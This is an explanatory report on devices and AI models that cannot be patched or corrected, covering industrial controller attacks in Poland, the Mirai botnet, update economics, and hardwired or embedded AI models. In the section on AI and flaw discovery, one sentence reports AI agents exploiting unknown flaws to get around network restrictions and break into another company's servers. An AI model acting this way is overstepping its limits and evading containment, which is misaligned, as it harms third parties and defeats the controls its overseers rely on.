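In all three cases, the owner has to limit who can reach the controller and what happens if somebody does. The main international standard is IEC 62443. Its part on system design, summarised in IEC (2020), requires an owner to divide a control system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the channels through which zones communicate. The owner must then assess the risk to each zone and conduit and set a target security level for it. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) gives American operators official guidance on protecting the same kinds of systems.

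A water company might put its controllers in one zone, the operators' screens in another and the office computers in a third. A firewall on the conduit between the first two could let the screens read the tank level but allow only one engineer's PC to send the controllers new programs. The controllers would still carry out any command they received, but far fewer machines could send them one.

Where the office only needs to see data from the control zone, the company can use a one-way link, whose hardware can send data out but not in. This is stronger than a firewall because it has no rules to misconfigure. But engineers can't do remote maintenance through it, so many plants can't use one everywhere.

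Monitoring doesn't stop an attacker's first command, but it may reveal an intruder who is still exploring. Rockwell recommends watching a controller's change log for edits that nobody ordered. An independent safety system protects against the physical consequences. It has its own sensors and controller, and it shuts the process down if, say, the pressure in a boiler passes a limit. It does this whatever the cause, so it works even against flaws that nobody has discovered. But it must be separate from the system it protects, and it can be vulnerable too, since Forescout's list of affected products included a Honeywell safety system.

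Many devices lack the physical switch that Rockwell recommends. Wetzels and colleagues found that only 17% of the devices they examined had separate modes for running and for programming. Engineers also have to turn the switch whenever they change the program, so an attacker can wait until then to act.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On December 29, 2025, during cold and snowy weather, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data across Poland's energy sector. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers.

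The attackers targeted equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. They loaded corrupted firmware into Hitachi controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on controllers made by the Polish company Mikronika. Grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska calculated that losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid.

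The attackers did this without needing an unpatchable flaw. Each farm's firewall was also its remote-access gateway, and staff could log in to it from the internet with only a password. Many controllers behind it still had their factory-set passwords. The Hitachi controllers could in principle have rejected the corrupted firmware by checking its signature, but three of the four firmware versions in use were too old to have this feature, and nobody had switched it on in the fourth. Even if it had been on, a known flaw would have let an attacker bypass the check until the owner installed a newer version. Manufacturing Business Technology warned that attackers can permanently damage devices that do not verify firmware, and advised operators who cannot update soon to plan for controllers that stop working.

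Some protections worked. Where an operator's PC at a farm had a different password from the usual one, the attackers failed to guess it and the PC survived. At the large heat plant, intruders had taken control of privileged accounts over several months, but security software detected and blocked their data-destroying program, and customers kept their heating.

The attackers did get through to the controllers at a smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 people. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed this only in August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months. A controller at the plant had a mobile connection to a private network that the grid operator managed. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces how the attackers entered this network through a router at a wind farm, found the controller, and logged in with its factory password.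 From there they could reach the plant's internal network behind the firewall, although the firewall rejected their attempts to log in to it.

The attackers spent a week exploring. On December 29 they stopped three types of Siemens controller, including an S7-1500, and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. According to CERT Polska's reconstruction, the attackers sent commands over the network, and there is no sign that they used the S7-1500's hardware flaw. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Backups don't prevent attacks, but these probably did more than any other measure to keep the outage short.

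The staff first blamed contractors, who were doing maintenance at the time. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the others. This suggests that other attacks on controllers have been mistaken for ordinary faults, though nobody can say how many.

It is also unclear how the attackers first got in, because they wiped the farms' firewalls, including the records that might have shown this. CERT Polska could not determine how they obtained the router's password, which the installer had changed from the factory setting. Resetting the Siemens controllers got the plant running but also erased their logs. Investigators also disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firms ESET and Dragos attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state-sponsored group Sandworm, while CERT Polska had pointed to a different group.

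The incident is good evidence for changing passwords, keeping backups and watching for intruders. It provides much less evidence about one-way links and independent safety systems, because CERT Polska's accounts do not describe either being tested.

### What the owner has to know and control

Compensating controls work only if the owner knows where a flawed device is and restricts what can reach it. The smaller heat plant didn't restrict access well enough, partly because the grid operator's private network let any connected device contact any other. A break-in at a wind farm therefore exposed the unrelated heat plant. CERT Polska found that this arrangement is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises plants that can't check such a network's settings to trust it no more than the internet, and to allow only the connections they need.

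Owners need more than a list of model names to find their vulnerable devices. Wetzels and colleagues found that weaknesses in ProConOS, software associated with Phoenix Contact, or in related protocols put controllers from 12 other manufacturers at risk. Official records had linked two earlier ProConOS flaws only to Phoenix Contact's products, so an owner of another brand could have read both notices and wrongly concluded that they did not apply. The team also found a few thousand of the vulnerable devices, including 1,255 in Italy, directly visible on the internet, where such equipment is not supposed to be.

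Isolation would help less with a flawed AI model. A factory that uses a frozen model to detect cracked parts can keep intruders away from its weights, but the model still has to process images of whatever comes down the line. If the factory switches to a shinier metal and the model begins to miss cracks, a firewall will not help. The factory would need something closer to the independent safety system, such as a second inspection that does not rely on the model.

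A utility can do more about an unpatchable controller than most people can about a home router, because it has engineers, locked rooms and some authority over its network. It can send someone to find the controller, move it behind a firewall and test the backup.

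## Why are home and office devices left without fixes, and what has it cost?

Few people think of a home router as a computer that needs maintenance. If a stranger takes it over, web pages still load, so the owner has no reason to investigate. The same is true of most cameras, video recorders and printers in small offices. In 2016, attackers used hundreds of thousands of these devices to knock large websites offline.

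### The Mirai botnet

A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker has taken over and controls together. Attackers commonly use botnets for denial-of-service attacks, in which all the computers send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its real visitors. The Mirai botnet, which emerged on August 1, 2016, consisted mainly of embedded devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked it for seven months.

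A device infected with Mirai contacted random internet addresses to find others that accepted remote logins, then tried factory-set usernames and passwords from a list of 62 pairs. If a pair worked, a server installed Mirai on the new device, which began searching too. The botnet had 834 devices after a minute and 64,500 after 20 hours.

"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for a distinctive mark in the messages Mirai sent to find new devices. Counting every address that sent such messages would have given 55.4 million, an overcount because home devices often change address. The paper instead counted the devices searching at the start of each hour. By that measure, Mirai held 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

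On September 21, Mirai hit Krebs on Security, a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average attack on the site. The hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than 1,000 gigabits per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. In October, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites by name, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The attacker was probably targeting gaming services that used Dyn, such as PlayStation, rather than those sites. From late September to February, Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. Their count excludes the attacks on Krebs and OVH, which came before their monitoring began.

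Mirai is weaker evidence about unpatchable devices than it may seem, because it got in through factory-set passwords, which owners could sometimes change. Restarting a device also removed Mirai, although it could get back in with the same password. The researchers could identify a device's type or maker from only 31.5% of the responses they collected, so nobody knows how many of the devices could have accepted a patch, but they found that many had little means of receiving one.

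### Deutsche Telekom's routers

One group of infected devices did have an update channel. On November 26, 2016, a new version of Mirai began exploiting a flaw in the function that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. The attack caused an outage at the German provider Deutsche Telekom and pushed the botnet to its peak. The company could update its routers automatically and soon sent out a patch.

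Several European networks suddenly appeared among the most infected that November. By December 10 they had dropped back, which Antonakakis and colleagues attribute to prompt patching. Most of the remaining infections were again in South America and Southeast Asia. The comparison is imperfect because Deutsche Telekom had the means to act, since it managed the routers itself, and a strong reason to, since its own customers had lost their connections.

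Infections also fell where there is no record of a patch. Between September and February, the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network dropped by 38,589, or 98.5%. The researchers suspect that some internet providers intervened. A provider can, for example, block remote logins to its customers' devices, a compensating control that protects thousands of homes at once. But not all providers did this, and infections on Telefónica's network in Argentina rose by 3,287 over the same period.

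### The chip maker, the device maker and the brand

Almost three years before Mirai, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2014) explained in *The Internet of Things Is Wildly Insecure* why so many home devices would be easy targets. He wrote that three companies typically contribute to a router, and none has much reason to maintain its software.

One company makes the router's chip. These chips are cheap and earn little profit, so the chipmaker adds a version of the Linux operating system and some other software, does as little engineering as it can, and moves on to the next chip. A second company, whose name often does not appear on the product, builds the router around the chip. The company whose brand is on the box may add a user interface and check that everything works. Once the router is on sale, the chipmaker and the manufacturer are busy with newer products, and the brand may not know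 how to fix software that others wrote.

The brand may not have the source code either. Chip makers often supply drivers, the programs that operate parts of the hardware, only in the form that the machine runs. Schneier considers this the worst part of the problem because, he says, nobody can properly patch a program without its source. He overstates this slightly, since skilled engineers can sometimes alter a finished program, but few brands would pay them to do it for an old router.

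This supply chain also makes it hard to find out which products a flaw affects. If routers from 20 brands use one chip maker's software, a flaw in that software affects all 20, and a brand that kept no list of components may not know that a warning about the chip applies to its product. The ProConOS flaws caused the same confusion in factories.

A new device may also contain old software. Schneier cited a survey of common home routers in which the software components were four to five years older than the router. Someone could have applied all the patches released in the meantime, but he thought this unlikely because it was nobody's job.

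He also predicted that easy-to-use tools would bring in unskilled attackers. On September 30, 2016, Mirai's source code appeared on a public forum, and rival operators soon ran their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another.

### Costs that fall on other people

Even a company that could easily patch its products may gain little from doing so, because an infected camera mostly harms people who didn't buy it. On the day of the Krebs attack, 41.5% of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. About half of Mirai's targets were in the United States. Owners had little reason to notice the infection, since most infected devices used an estimated bandwidth of less than 250 bytes per second when searching for other devices to infect.

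Economists call a cost that a sale imposes on outsiders an externality. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 cameras, and patching them would cost $200,000 a year. If the unpatched cameras later help cause $5 million of damage to websites, the patches would have been well worth their cost to society. But the company has little reason to spend the money, because the websites are not its customers and its customers' cameras still work.

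Owners bear some of the harm. Schneier reports that criminals compromised 4.5 million home routers in Brazil to commit financial fraud. But a fraud victim is unlikely to trace the loss to the router, and so is unlikely to demand a safer one next time.

Internet providers bear more of the cost than most. They take the support calls when a customer's connection fails, and they may have to replace a router that they can't update. Schneier says a replacement can easily use up a year's profit from that customer, so he expected large providers to push for better devices. Deutsche Telekom's response fits this expectation, which is plausible for routers that providers buy in bulk and supply to customers, but less so for cameras that customers buy in shops.

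### What a buyer can find out

Some buyers would pay more for a device with long support if they could recognise one. In September and October 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, checked how easily buyers could identify such devices. They chose 184 connected products in 64 categories, from light bulbs to hearing aids. For each product, they spent up to three minutes on the manufacturer's product page and up to three more on a Google search.

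The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) found that 163 of the 184 product pages (88.6%) did not say how long the manufacturer would provide updates. The Google search did not find this information for 124 products (67.4%), but it did for 43 products whose pages had omitted it, often on another page of the manufacturer's site. Using both methods, a buyer could have found some answer for 64 products and none for the other 120.

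Some of the answers were useless or wrong. Two product pages promised "lifetime" support, but one product's support page gave an end date in 2028, and the other's said security updates had stopped in 2021. For a third product, Google's AI-written summary gave three to six months of software support, a figure taken from a sentence about battery life.

The three-minute limit probably makes manufacturers look somewhat less forthcoming than they are, since staff did not open manuals or warranty documents. But the FTC chose products largely from lists of recommended and tested devices, so the survey may have missed the cheapest cameras from obscure brands, whose makers are unlikely to disclose more.

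When buyers can't compare support, manufacturers have no reason to compete on it. A company that charges $50 for a camera with ten years of patches will lose sales to one that charges $40 for a similar camera with two years, because the two look identical in the shop. Honest companies that notice this will cut support too. A clear label would help with this problem, but not with the harm to people other than the buyer, because a buyer who knows that a camera will lose support in two years may still prefer to save $10. This is one reason the EU Cyber Resilience Act and similar laws go beyond labels.

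### Manufacturers that close or lose interest

Bradley and Barrera (2023) write in *Escaping Vendor Mortality* that a manufacturer can keep a promise of updates only if it still exists, wants to support the device, and has the people and tools to do so. They say cheap home devices are usually supported for only one or two years, although most of the electronics inside can last for decades.

Charging for updates, as companies already do with business software, would give a manufacturer a steady income and a reason to keep supporting an old product. But Bradley and Barrera point out that a subscription only addresses motivation. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, the updates stop, even if many customers are willing to pay.

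Publishing the source code would let volunteers write patches, but a device that checks signatures would still reject any patch not signed with the manufacturer's key. Bradley and Barrera propose designing devices on the assumption that their manufacturer will disappear. A device would detect signs of this, such as a long silence from the manufacturer's servers, and then switch to a community update channel if one existed.

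This would create new risks. Attackers who blocked the manufacturer's messages for long enough might trigger the switch early. The secret keys that protect the new channel would also have to stay safe for decades, during which someone might leak or break them. Somebody would still have to write the patches, and while volunteers might do that for a popular thermostat, they probably wouldn't for a camera that sold 3,000 units.

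Bradley and Barrera's proposal also excludes devices that run Linux. Their reason is that Linux developers take care to keep it compatible with old programs, so many old machines can keep working. But the routers Schneier described ran Linux, and compatibility did not help their owners get fixes, because the drivers came without source code.

### Goods that outlast their software

The problem is worse for products that people expect to keep for a long time. In a research project for the European Commission, Leverett, Clayton and Anderson examined what would happen to safety rules as cars, medical devices, appliances and toys went online. In *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'* (2017), they asked how anyone could write software that would need security patches for the next 30 years, which they treated as a question for both engineers and economists.

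*Making Security Sustainable* (Anderson, 2018) explains why even a willing manufacturer would struggle to keep patching old devices. Patching software that is only five years old is already hard. Programmers use tools such as compilers to turn source code into something a device can run, and old versions of these tools often don't work on modern computers. The manufacturer may have to keep a room of old machines, disconnected from the internet, just to produce patches. Switching to a newer compiler can introduce flaws. For example, a programmer may add an instruction to wipe a secret key from memory after use. A newer compiler may remove that instruction to save time because it doesn't affect the program's result, which leaves the key exposed.

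Software support for cars can end years before people stop driving them. According to Anderson, the average British car was about 14 years old when scrapped, while carmakers believed their responsibility for upgrades ended five years after they sold the last car of a model. Most cars in Africa arrive second-hand and stay on the road for as long as anyone can repair them. Anderson asks who will write patches for them in 25 years' time.

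Replacing products sooner would avoid the need for such old patches but would waste hardware that still works. Making a car causes roughly as much carbon pollution as the fuel it burns over its life, so Anderson objects strongly to shortening that life. He expects markets to settle part of the question of who should pay for maintenance, because firms that earn money from a car's components have a reason to help maintain its software. He expects the law to settle another part, but admits that nobody really knows how best to divide the cost.

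### How exposure adds up

A simple formula shows why long-lived products are a particular problem. Suppose that people find flaws in a device's software at a steady rate of *r* a year, and that the device stays in use for *L* years. Over its life, people will find *rL* flaws. If nobody can patch the device, a flaw found on the first day stays open for *L* years and one found on the last day for almost none, so the average flaw stays open for *L*/2 years. The total exposure is therefore

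*rL* × *L*/2 = *rL*²/2 flaw-years.

If the manufacturer patches each flaw after a short delay of *d* years, each flaw stays open for only *d* years, and the total is about *rLd*. (This slightly overstates the exposure, because a flaw found just before the owner discards the device does not stay open for the full delay.)

For illustration, suppose a device lasts 15 years and people find two flaws in it every five years (*r* = 0.4), or six in total. The device accumulates 0.4 × 15²/2 = 45 flaw-years if it can't be patched, compared with 0.4 × 15 × 0.25 = 1.5 if patches arrive after three months (*d* = 0.25). Keeping it for 30 years would quadruple the unpatchable device's exposure to 180 flaw-years but only double the patched device's to 3.

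Most home devices fall between these extremes because their manufacturers support them for a while and then stop. The next table applies the same figures to a device that has no open flaws when support ends.

| Years of support | Flaw-years during support | Flaw-years afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 33.8 | 34 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

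Even with two years of support, which Bradley and Barrera consider typical, the device accumulates about three-quarters as much exposure as one that is never patched.

The formula assumes that people find flaws at a constant rate. If they found all six flaws in the second half of the device's life, the unpatchable device would accumulate only 22.5 flaw-years. Old components raise the total. If the software was four years old when the device went on sale, and nobody had applied the patches from those years, the device would start with an average of 1.6 known flaws. Over 15 years these would add 24 flaw-years, for a total of 69.

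It also assumes that owners install every patch. If they installed only a quarter, as pacemaker patients did, and never caught up on the rest, average exposure would be about 34 flaw-years instead of 1.5. Updates for home devices usually include earlier fixes, so an owner who skips one and installs the next would have less exposure than this.

The last assumption, that all flaws are equally serious, matters most. Flaw-years do not measure harm. Mirai needed only one working password, so a second flaw in the same camera would have added little. For this kind of attack, the time a device spends with at least one open flaw may be a better guide. If people find flaws at random times but at the same average rate, the unpatchable device has at least one open flaw for about 12.5 of its 15 years, and the patched device for about 1.4. By this measure, the patched device is about nine times better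 rather than 30 times better.

### AI and the rate of discovery

AI systems that find flaws could increase *r*. If *r* tripled to 1.2, the unpatchable device's exposure would rise from 45 to 135 flaw-years, and the patched device's from 1.5 to 4.5. But AI might also help the manufacturer write patches. If it cut the delay from three months to one, the patched device's exposure would return to 1.5 flaw-years. The unpatchable device's exposure would stay at 135 because it can't receive patches.

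Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, compared AI systems' ability to exploit software flaws with their ability to repair them. They gave three systems 209 publicly disclosed flaws in how software handles memory. For each flaw, a system had to produce a working attack in one task and a repair in another.

| AI model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
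|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

Two of the models were better at attacking. The third was slightly better at repair, but the difference could be due to chance. AI systems were also tested on five pieces of software with non-public tasks, some involving flaws that nobody had yet patched. Repair scores were higher than attack scores on two and lower on three. In separate cryptography tests, repair scores were higher. AI therefore does not clearly favour attackers when both sides can act on what they learn.

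GPT-5.5's 178 repairs would be useless to the owner of a camera that can't accept them, while its 201 attacks would still work. Even for devices that can be updated, the figures probably overstate how well defenders would do. To pass, a repair had to build into working software, which requires source code that a router brand may not have. A repair that stops the original attack may also fail to stop another. In a separate experiment, Heldt and colleagues found that after an AI defender had blocked the first attack, another succeeded in 92 of 524 tests.

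None of this measures how fast AI finds new flaws. In the main comparison, the systems received details of how each program crashed, so they did not have to find the flaw from scratch. There is some evidence that AI systems can find flaws unaided. Heldt and colleagues recount that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions, and broke into servers at the AI company Hugging Face. But the targets were modern systems, and the incident is weak evidence of how fast AI will find flaws in ten-year-old cameras. The rate could rise sharply, because old software has had little maintenance and the same code is in many products. The rate could also matter less than the formula implies, because many attackers may not need new flaws. Mirai's operators took over hundreds of thousands of devices with a list of passwords.

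Discovering a flaw can help defenders even when they can't patch it. An internet provider that learns of the flaw before attackers do can block the traffic an attack would need, and a business can replace the device. But they have to find the device first. As Antonakakis and colleagues point out, a camera gives no public sign of who owns it, and its manufacturer often has no way to contact the owner. They suggested that devices should report their model and firmware version to the local network. A home router could then cut off outside access to devices with known flaws, though this would not help if the flawed device were the router itself.

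## Which AI models are already in use with no path to correction?

The clearest example of an AI model in use that nobody can rewrite is the language model built into the circuits of HC1, a server chip that the Toronto company Taalas launched in February 2026. The operator can still replace the chip, which a city cannot easily do with a sensor buried in a road. A product or service may therefore be correctable even when the model inside it cannot be changed. AI has versions of all four kinds of unpatchable device, and they differ mainly in what can still be changed and who can change it.

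### Models built into silicon

An ordinary AI chip keeps a model's weights in rewritable memory and fetches them again for every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, attribute most of the system's power use to this fetching. A chip with the weights built into its circuits doesn't need to fetch them, and it can also be simpler. For one superconducting chip design, *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) estimates that programmable weights would need 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as fixed ones, plus memory to hold them. The ratio may not apply to ordinary chips, but it shows why an engineer might give up the ability to change a model.

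Taalas's HC1 chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The weights are in ROM, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, claims that HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the best alternative, with a tenth of the power.

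HC1 has a known defect in its weights that no update can remove. Taalas stored the weights at very low precision, as a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges that this makes the model somewhat worse than the same model on a graphics processor. His remedy is a second generation of chips that uses 4-bit numbers.

New weights always require a new chip, though SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the Taalas chip's more than 100 layers have to change. The Next Platform says customers can go from new weights to working cards in two months. SiliconANGLE gives two months as the time to "tape-out", when a finished design goes to the factory. If SiliconANGLE is right, manufacturing would add to the wait. Even if working cards took only two months, 10,000 chips with one known flaw would accumulate about 1,700 flaw-years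 before the first replacement arrived.

For now the delay matters little, because Taalas offers the HC1 as a test service over the internet and could switch the service off the same day if the model proved dangerous. Each HC1 card draws about 200 watts and goes into a server. The US chipmaker AMD, which agreed on August 6, 2026 to buy Taalas, also wants to use Taalas's chips in data centres, next to its own graphics processors.

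Fixed weights would be a bigger problem in a car or a robot, and researchers are designing chips for both. In *ROMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a chip with 1.86 gigabytes of ROM, enough for a compressed language model of 3 to 8 billion weights. They chose ROM partly because it needs about a third of the area per bit of SRAM, the fast rewritable memory on most chips. Their figures come from design software. The chip would draw an estimated 33 watts, which is too much for a phone but not for a car.

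Wang and colleagues reply that the underlying models have nearly stopped improving, so manufacturers will need to update them only over a period of years. Even if this is true of average quality, a model that is as good as its successor on average can still have a particular error that somebody needs to correct. The forecast is doubtful too. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also favours fixed hardware, proposes releasing new chips about once a year to keep pace with new versions of the leading models.

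Yearly replacement is expensive but may be affordable for a large operator. Liu and colleagues estimated the cost of building GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, into a set of 16 chips. The simplest method would need $6 billion of photomasks, the stencils that factories use to print each layer of a chip. Liu and colleagues instead put the weights only in some of the upper wiring layers, so that all 16 chips share most of their masks. This reduced the estimated one-off cost to $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later change of weights. They estimate that over three years the system would do 12.65 times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's H100 processors if its weights never changed, and 8.57 times as much with a new set every year. Annual correction would therefore reduce the advantage by about a third. But these estimates are for data centres, where staff can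 swap the chips, while a carmaker would also have to bring in every car.

### What an adapter can change

Most of these designs allow limited changes through an adapter, a small set of extra weights in rewritable memory. The chip runs the input through both the fixed weights and the adapter and adds the results. HC1 and ROMA both support the most common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input *x* by a large table of weights, *W*. With LoRA, the layer instead computes

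*Wx* + *ABx*,

where *A* and *B* are two much thinner tables. As *TOM* (2026), another ROM-based design, points out, *W* itself stays untouched. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If *A* is 16 columns wide and *B* is 16 rows high, together they contain only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The number 16 is called the adapter's rank.

The adapter's rank limits how many independent corrections it can make. In a single layer, a rank-16 adapter can produce any desired output for up to 16 unrelated inputs, but with more than that it generally can't match every output exactly. A consistent fault, such as answering in the wrong format, might need only a few corrections, but thousands of unrelated factual errors would probably need far more than a small adapter can make.

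*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adapters on four language models with very low-precision weights, the kind its ROM chip is meant to hold. The table shows the results for the model with 7 billion weights, whose adapter increased the number of weights by only 0.22%.

| Test | Fixed weights only | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, exact answers (SQuAD) | 3.80 | 12.13 |
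| The same questions, with partial credit | 32.52 | 40.84 |
| Questions that require reasoning about a text, with partial credit (DROP) | 10.76 | 15.09 |
| Summaries, overlap with a human-written version (Gigaword) | 20.86 | 23.33 |
| Predicting text (WikiText-2; lower is better) | 15.10 | 14.84 |

The adapter more than tripled the share of exact answers, but the model still gave no exact answer 88% of the time. A bigger adapter helped only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues attached adapters to all seven weight tables in each block instead of three, the extra weights rose to 0.59% and exact answers to 13.61%. The experiment tested whether adapters could make a model better at particular tasks, not whether they could remove a dangerous behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about correcting flaws.

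*HaShiFlex* (2025) describes a chip for image models whose fixed layers turn a picture into a list of features, which a final rewritable layer uses to choose a label. The owner could add a new label by rewriting the final layer, provided that the fixed layers already pick up the relevant differences. If they produce the same features for a plastic bag and a rock, no new final layer can tell the two apart.

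An adapter also needs its own update channel. SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so the device has to store the adapter in other rewritable memory and load it at every startup. If somebody deletes the adapter or stops it from loading, the original behaviour returns. The corrections that some chips load for flawed ROM code have the same weakness.

### Small models on microcontrollers

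Far more ordinary devices use microcontrollers, cheap single-chip computers that can run on a battery. Engineers call AI on such chips TinyML. *Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture* (Samanta, Saha and Ghosh, 2026) describes farm devices that identify diseased tomato plants, detect pests by sound and control irrigation.

Developers usually train a model for a microcontroller on a larger computer, then compress its weights. With TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, one of the most common tools, they then build the model into the firmware and set aside a fixed amount of memory for it. Replacing the model therefore usually requires new firmware, and the new model has to fit in the same small space.

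*From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports that these devices often have less than a megabyte of flash memory for both programs and models. A careful manufacturer keeps the old firmware until the new version has started correctly, because a power cut during an update could otherwise leave the device useless. But if the firmware and model take up 600 kilobytes, a device with one megabyte of flash has no room for two copies. The manufacturer then has to overwrite the only working version or leave the model unchanged.

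Security is another obstacle to updates. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) cites an earlier survey's finding that TLS, the standard protection for internet connections, needs too much computing power for TinyML devices. This seems too broad, since the paper's own table lists TLS among the protections for such devices. The finding may hold only for the weakest chips. The same survey describes secure boot as practical, so a device may be able to check the signature on its firmware even if it can't encrypt the download. Somvanshi and colleagues identify the security of over-the-air updates as a research gap.

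Samanta and colleagues found a recurring pattern in which the devices run models locally while a central organisation handles training, retraining and version control. A farmer's sensor can keep working for months without a connection, but someone else has to notice that the crop or the climate has changed and send a new model. Somvanshi and colleagues describe techniques that let a device adjust its own weights, which might reduce this dependence. However, a sensor that classifies a diseased leaf as healthy has no way to detect the error, so it can't learn from it unless someone supplies the correct label.

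Most AI models on microcontrollers could probably be corrected in principle, because flash memory is rewritable. A technician with a cable could often replace the model even if the manufacturer provided no remote updates. But at 20 minutes per device, including the walk between them, updating 10,000 soil sensors would take about 3,300 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Because the sensors are cheap, the owner would be more likely to replace them or put up with the errors.

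It is hard to tell from published studies which devices could take a larger replacement model. Samanta and colleagues found that researchers do not consistently report how much flash and working memory their models use. They recommend comparing development tools partly by how they handle model updates.

### Open-weight copies and absent makers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for others to download. It can later replace the file on its own website with a better one, but it has no connection to the copies people have already made. *AI/ML Model Cards in Edge AI Cyberinfrastructure* (Plale, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can download, alter and run such models anywhere. One trained model can lead to many saved files, each of which users can package and run on many machines. If a model led to 20 altered versions, each installed on 500 devices,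 its developer would have 10,000 copies to find, many under other names.

Bajic writes that Taalas chose Llama for the HC1 partly because it was openly available, which kept the arrangements simple. If Meta published a corrected Llama 3.1 8B, every existing HC1 would still run the old version. Meta could not change this even with Taalas's help, because the weights are part of the chip.

Unlike HC1, most downloaded copies are files on ordinary computers, and whoever holds a file can replace it, retrain it or add an adapter. An open-weight model's developer doesn't control these copies, but users can correct them if they learn of the flaw and care about it. Users who prefer the old behaviour can keep it.

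The situation is usually worse for a closed product whose maker has gone, since the training data and tools may have gone too. In Help Net Security's *Edge computing's biggest lie*, Piotr Buliński, chief technology officer of Qbee, describes "frozen devices", whose software nobody can rebuild because the original tools are missing or too old. Qbee helps companies update their devices, so it benefits from this worry, but Ross Anderson described the same problem with old compilers in cars.

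AI makes it harder for another company to take over an abandoned product. Samanta and colleagues point out that the software used to convert a model for a particular chip affects the model's speed and memory use, even if its design stays the same. A company that took over a product and still had the model's weights might therefore retrain the model successfully, then find that it no longer fitted on the device.

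### Replacements that the owner can't install

Sometimes better weights exist and the device could accept them, but the owner can't stop using the device long enough to install them. Buliński says that if an AI model is monitoring a fast production line, a ten-minute restart can leave the factory unable to detect failures. He describes two solutions. The manufacturer can separate the model from the operating system, so the device can swap models without restarting. The manufacturer can also give the device two identical sets of software, so the new model can load and pass its checks on one while the other keeps working. Both need spare memory and planning before the sale, so they do little for equipment already in the factory.

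Regulation can delay corrections to medical models. Suppose a regulator has approved a model that looks for tumours in scans, and the manufacturer then trains a version that misses fewer of them. If the change needs a new approval, the hospital has to use the older version until the approval arrives, even though the scanner could load the new one in minutes. Unlike the weights in HC1, which will never change, these weights can be replaced if the regulator approves the new version.

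Distance can have a similar effect for a while. Samanta and colleagues describe farm drones that analyse images on board to reduce the need for communication. If a drone flies without a radio link, the operator can't replace its model's weights until it lands. For a drone that returns every day, this wait is short compared with the time needed to collect examples of the error, retrain the model and test it. A wildlife camera in a remote forest may not get an update until somebody visits. Plale and colleagues say that traditional edge AI systems either use one fixed model or need manual reconfiguration when conditions change.

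### Models that cannot be corrected and models that merely are not

In the table below, only the first model has weights that nobody can ever change.

| Model | Can the weights change? | What a correction would take |
|---|---|---|
| Llama in Taalas's HC1 | No | A new chip, or an adapter for some faults |
| Microcontroller model with no remote updates | Usually, by cable | A new model that fits, and a visit to each device |
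| Downloaded open-weight copy | Yes | A user who knows about the flaw and acts |
| Model in a device whose maker has closed | Perhaps | Training data, working tools and any signing key |
| Medical model locked to an approved version | Yes, with permission | Approval of the new version |
| Model in a drone without a radio link | Yes, after landing | New weights, ready when it returns |

Models in the other rows may still never be corrected. Rewritable memory doesn't help a farmer with 10,000 inaccurate sensors if nobody will pay for the visits to update them. A buyer can check whether a particular person or company has the means, the permission and a reason to make the correction.

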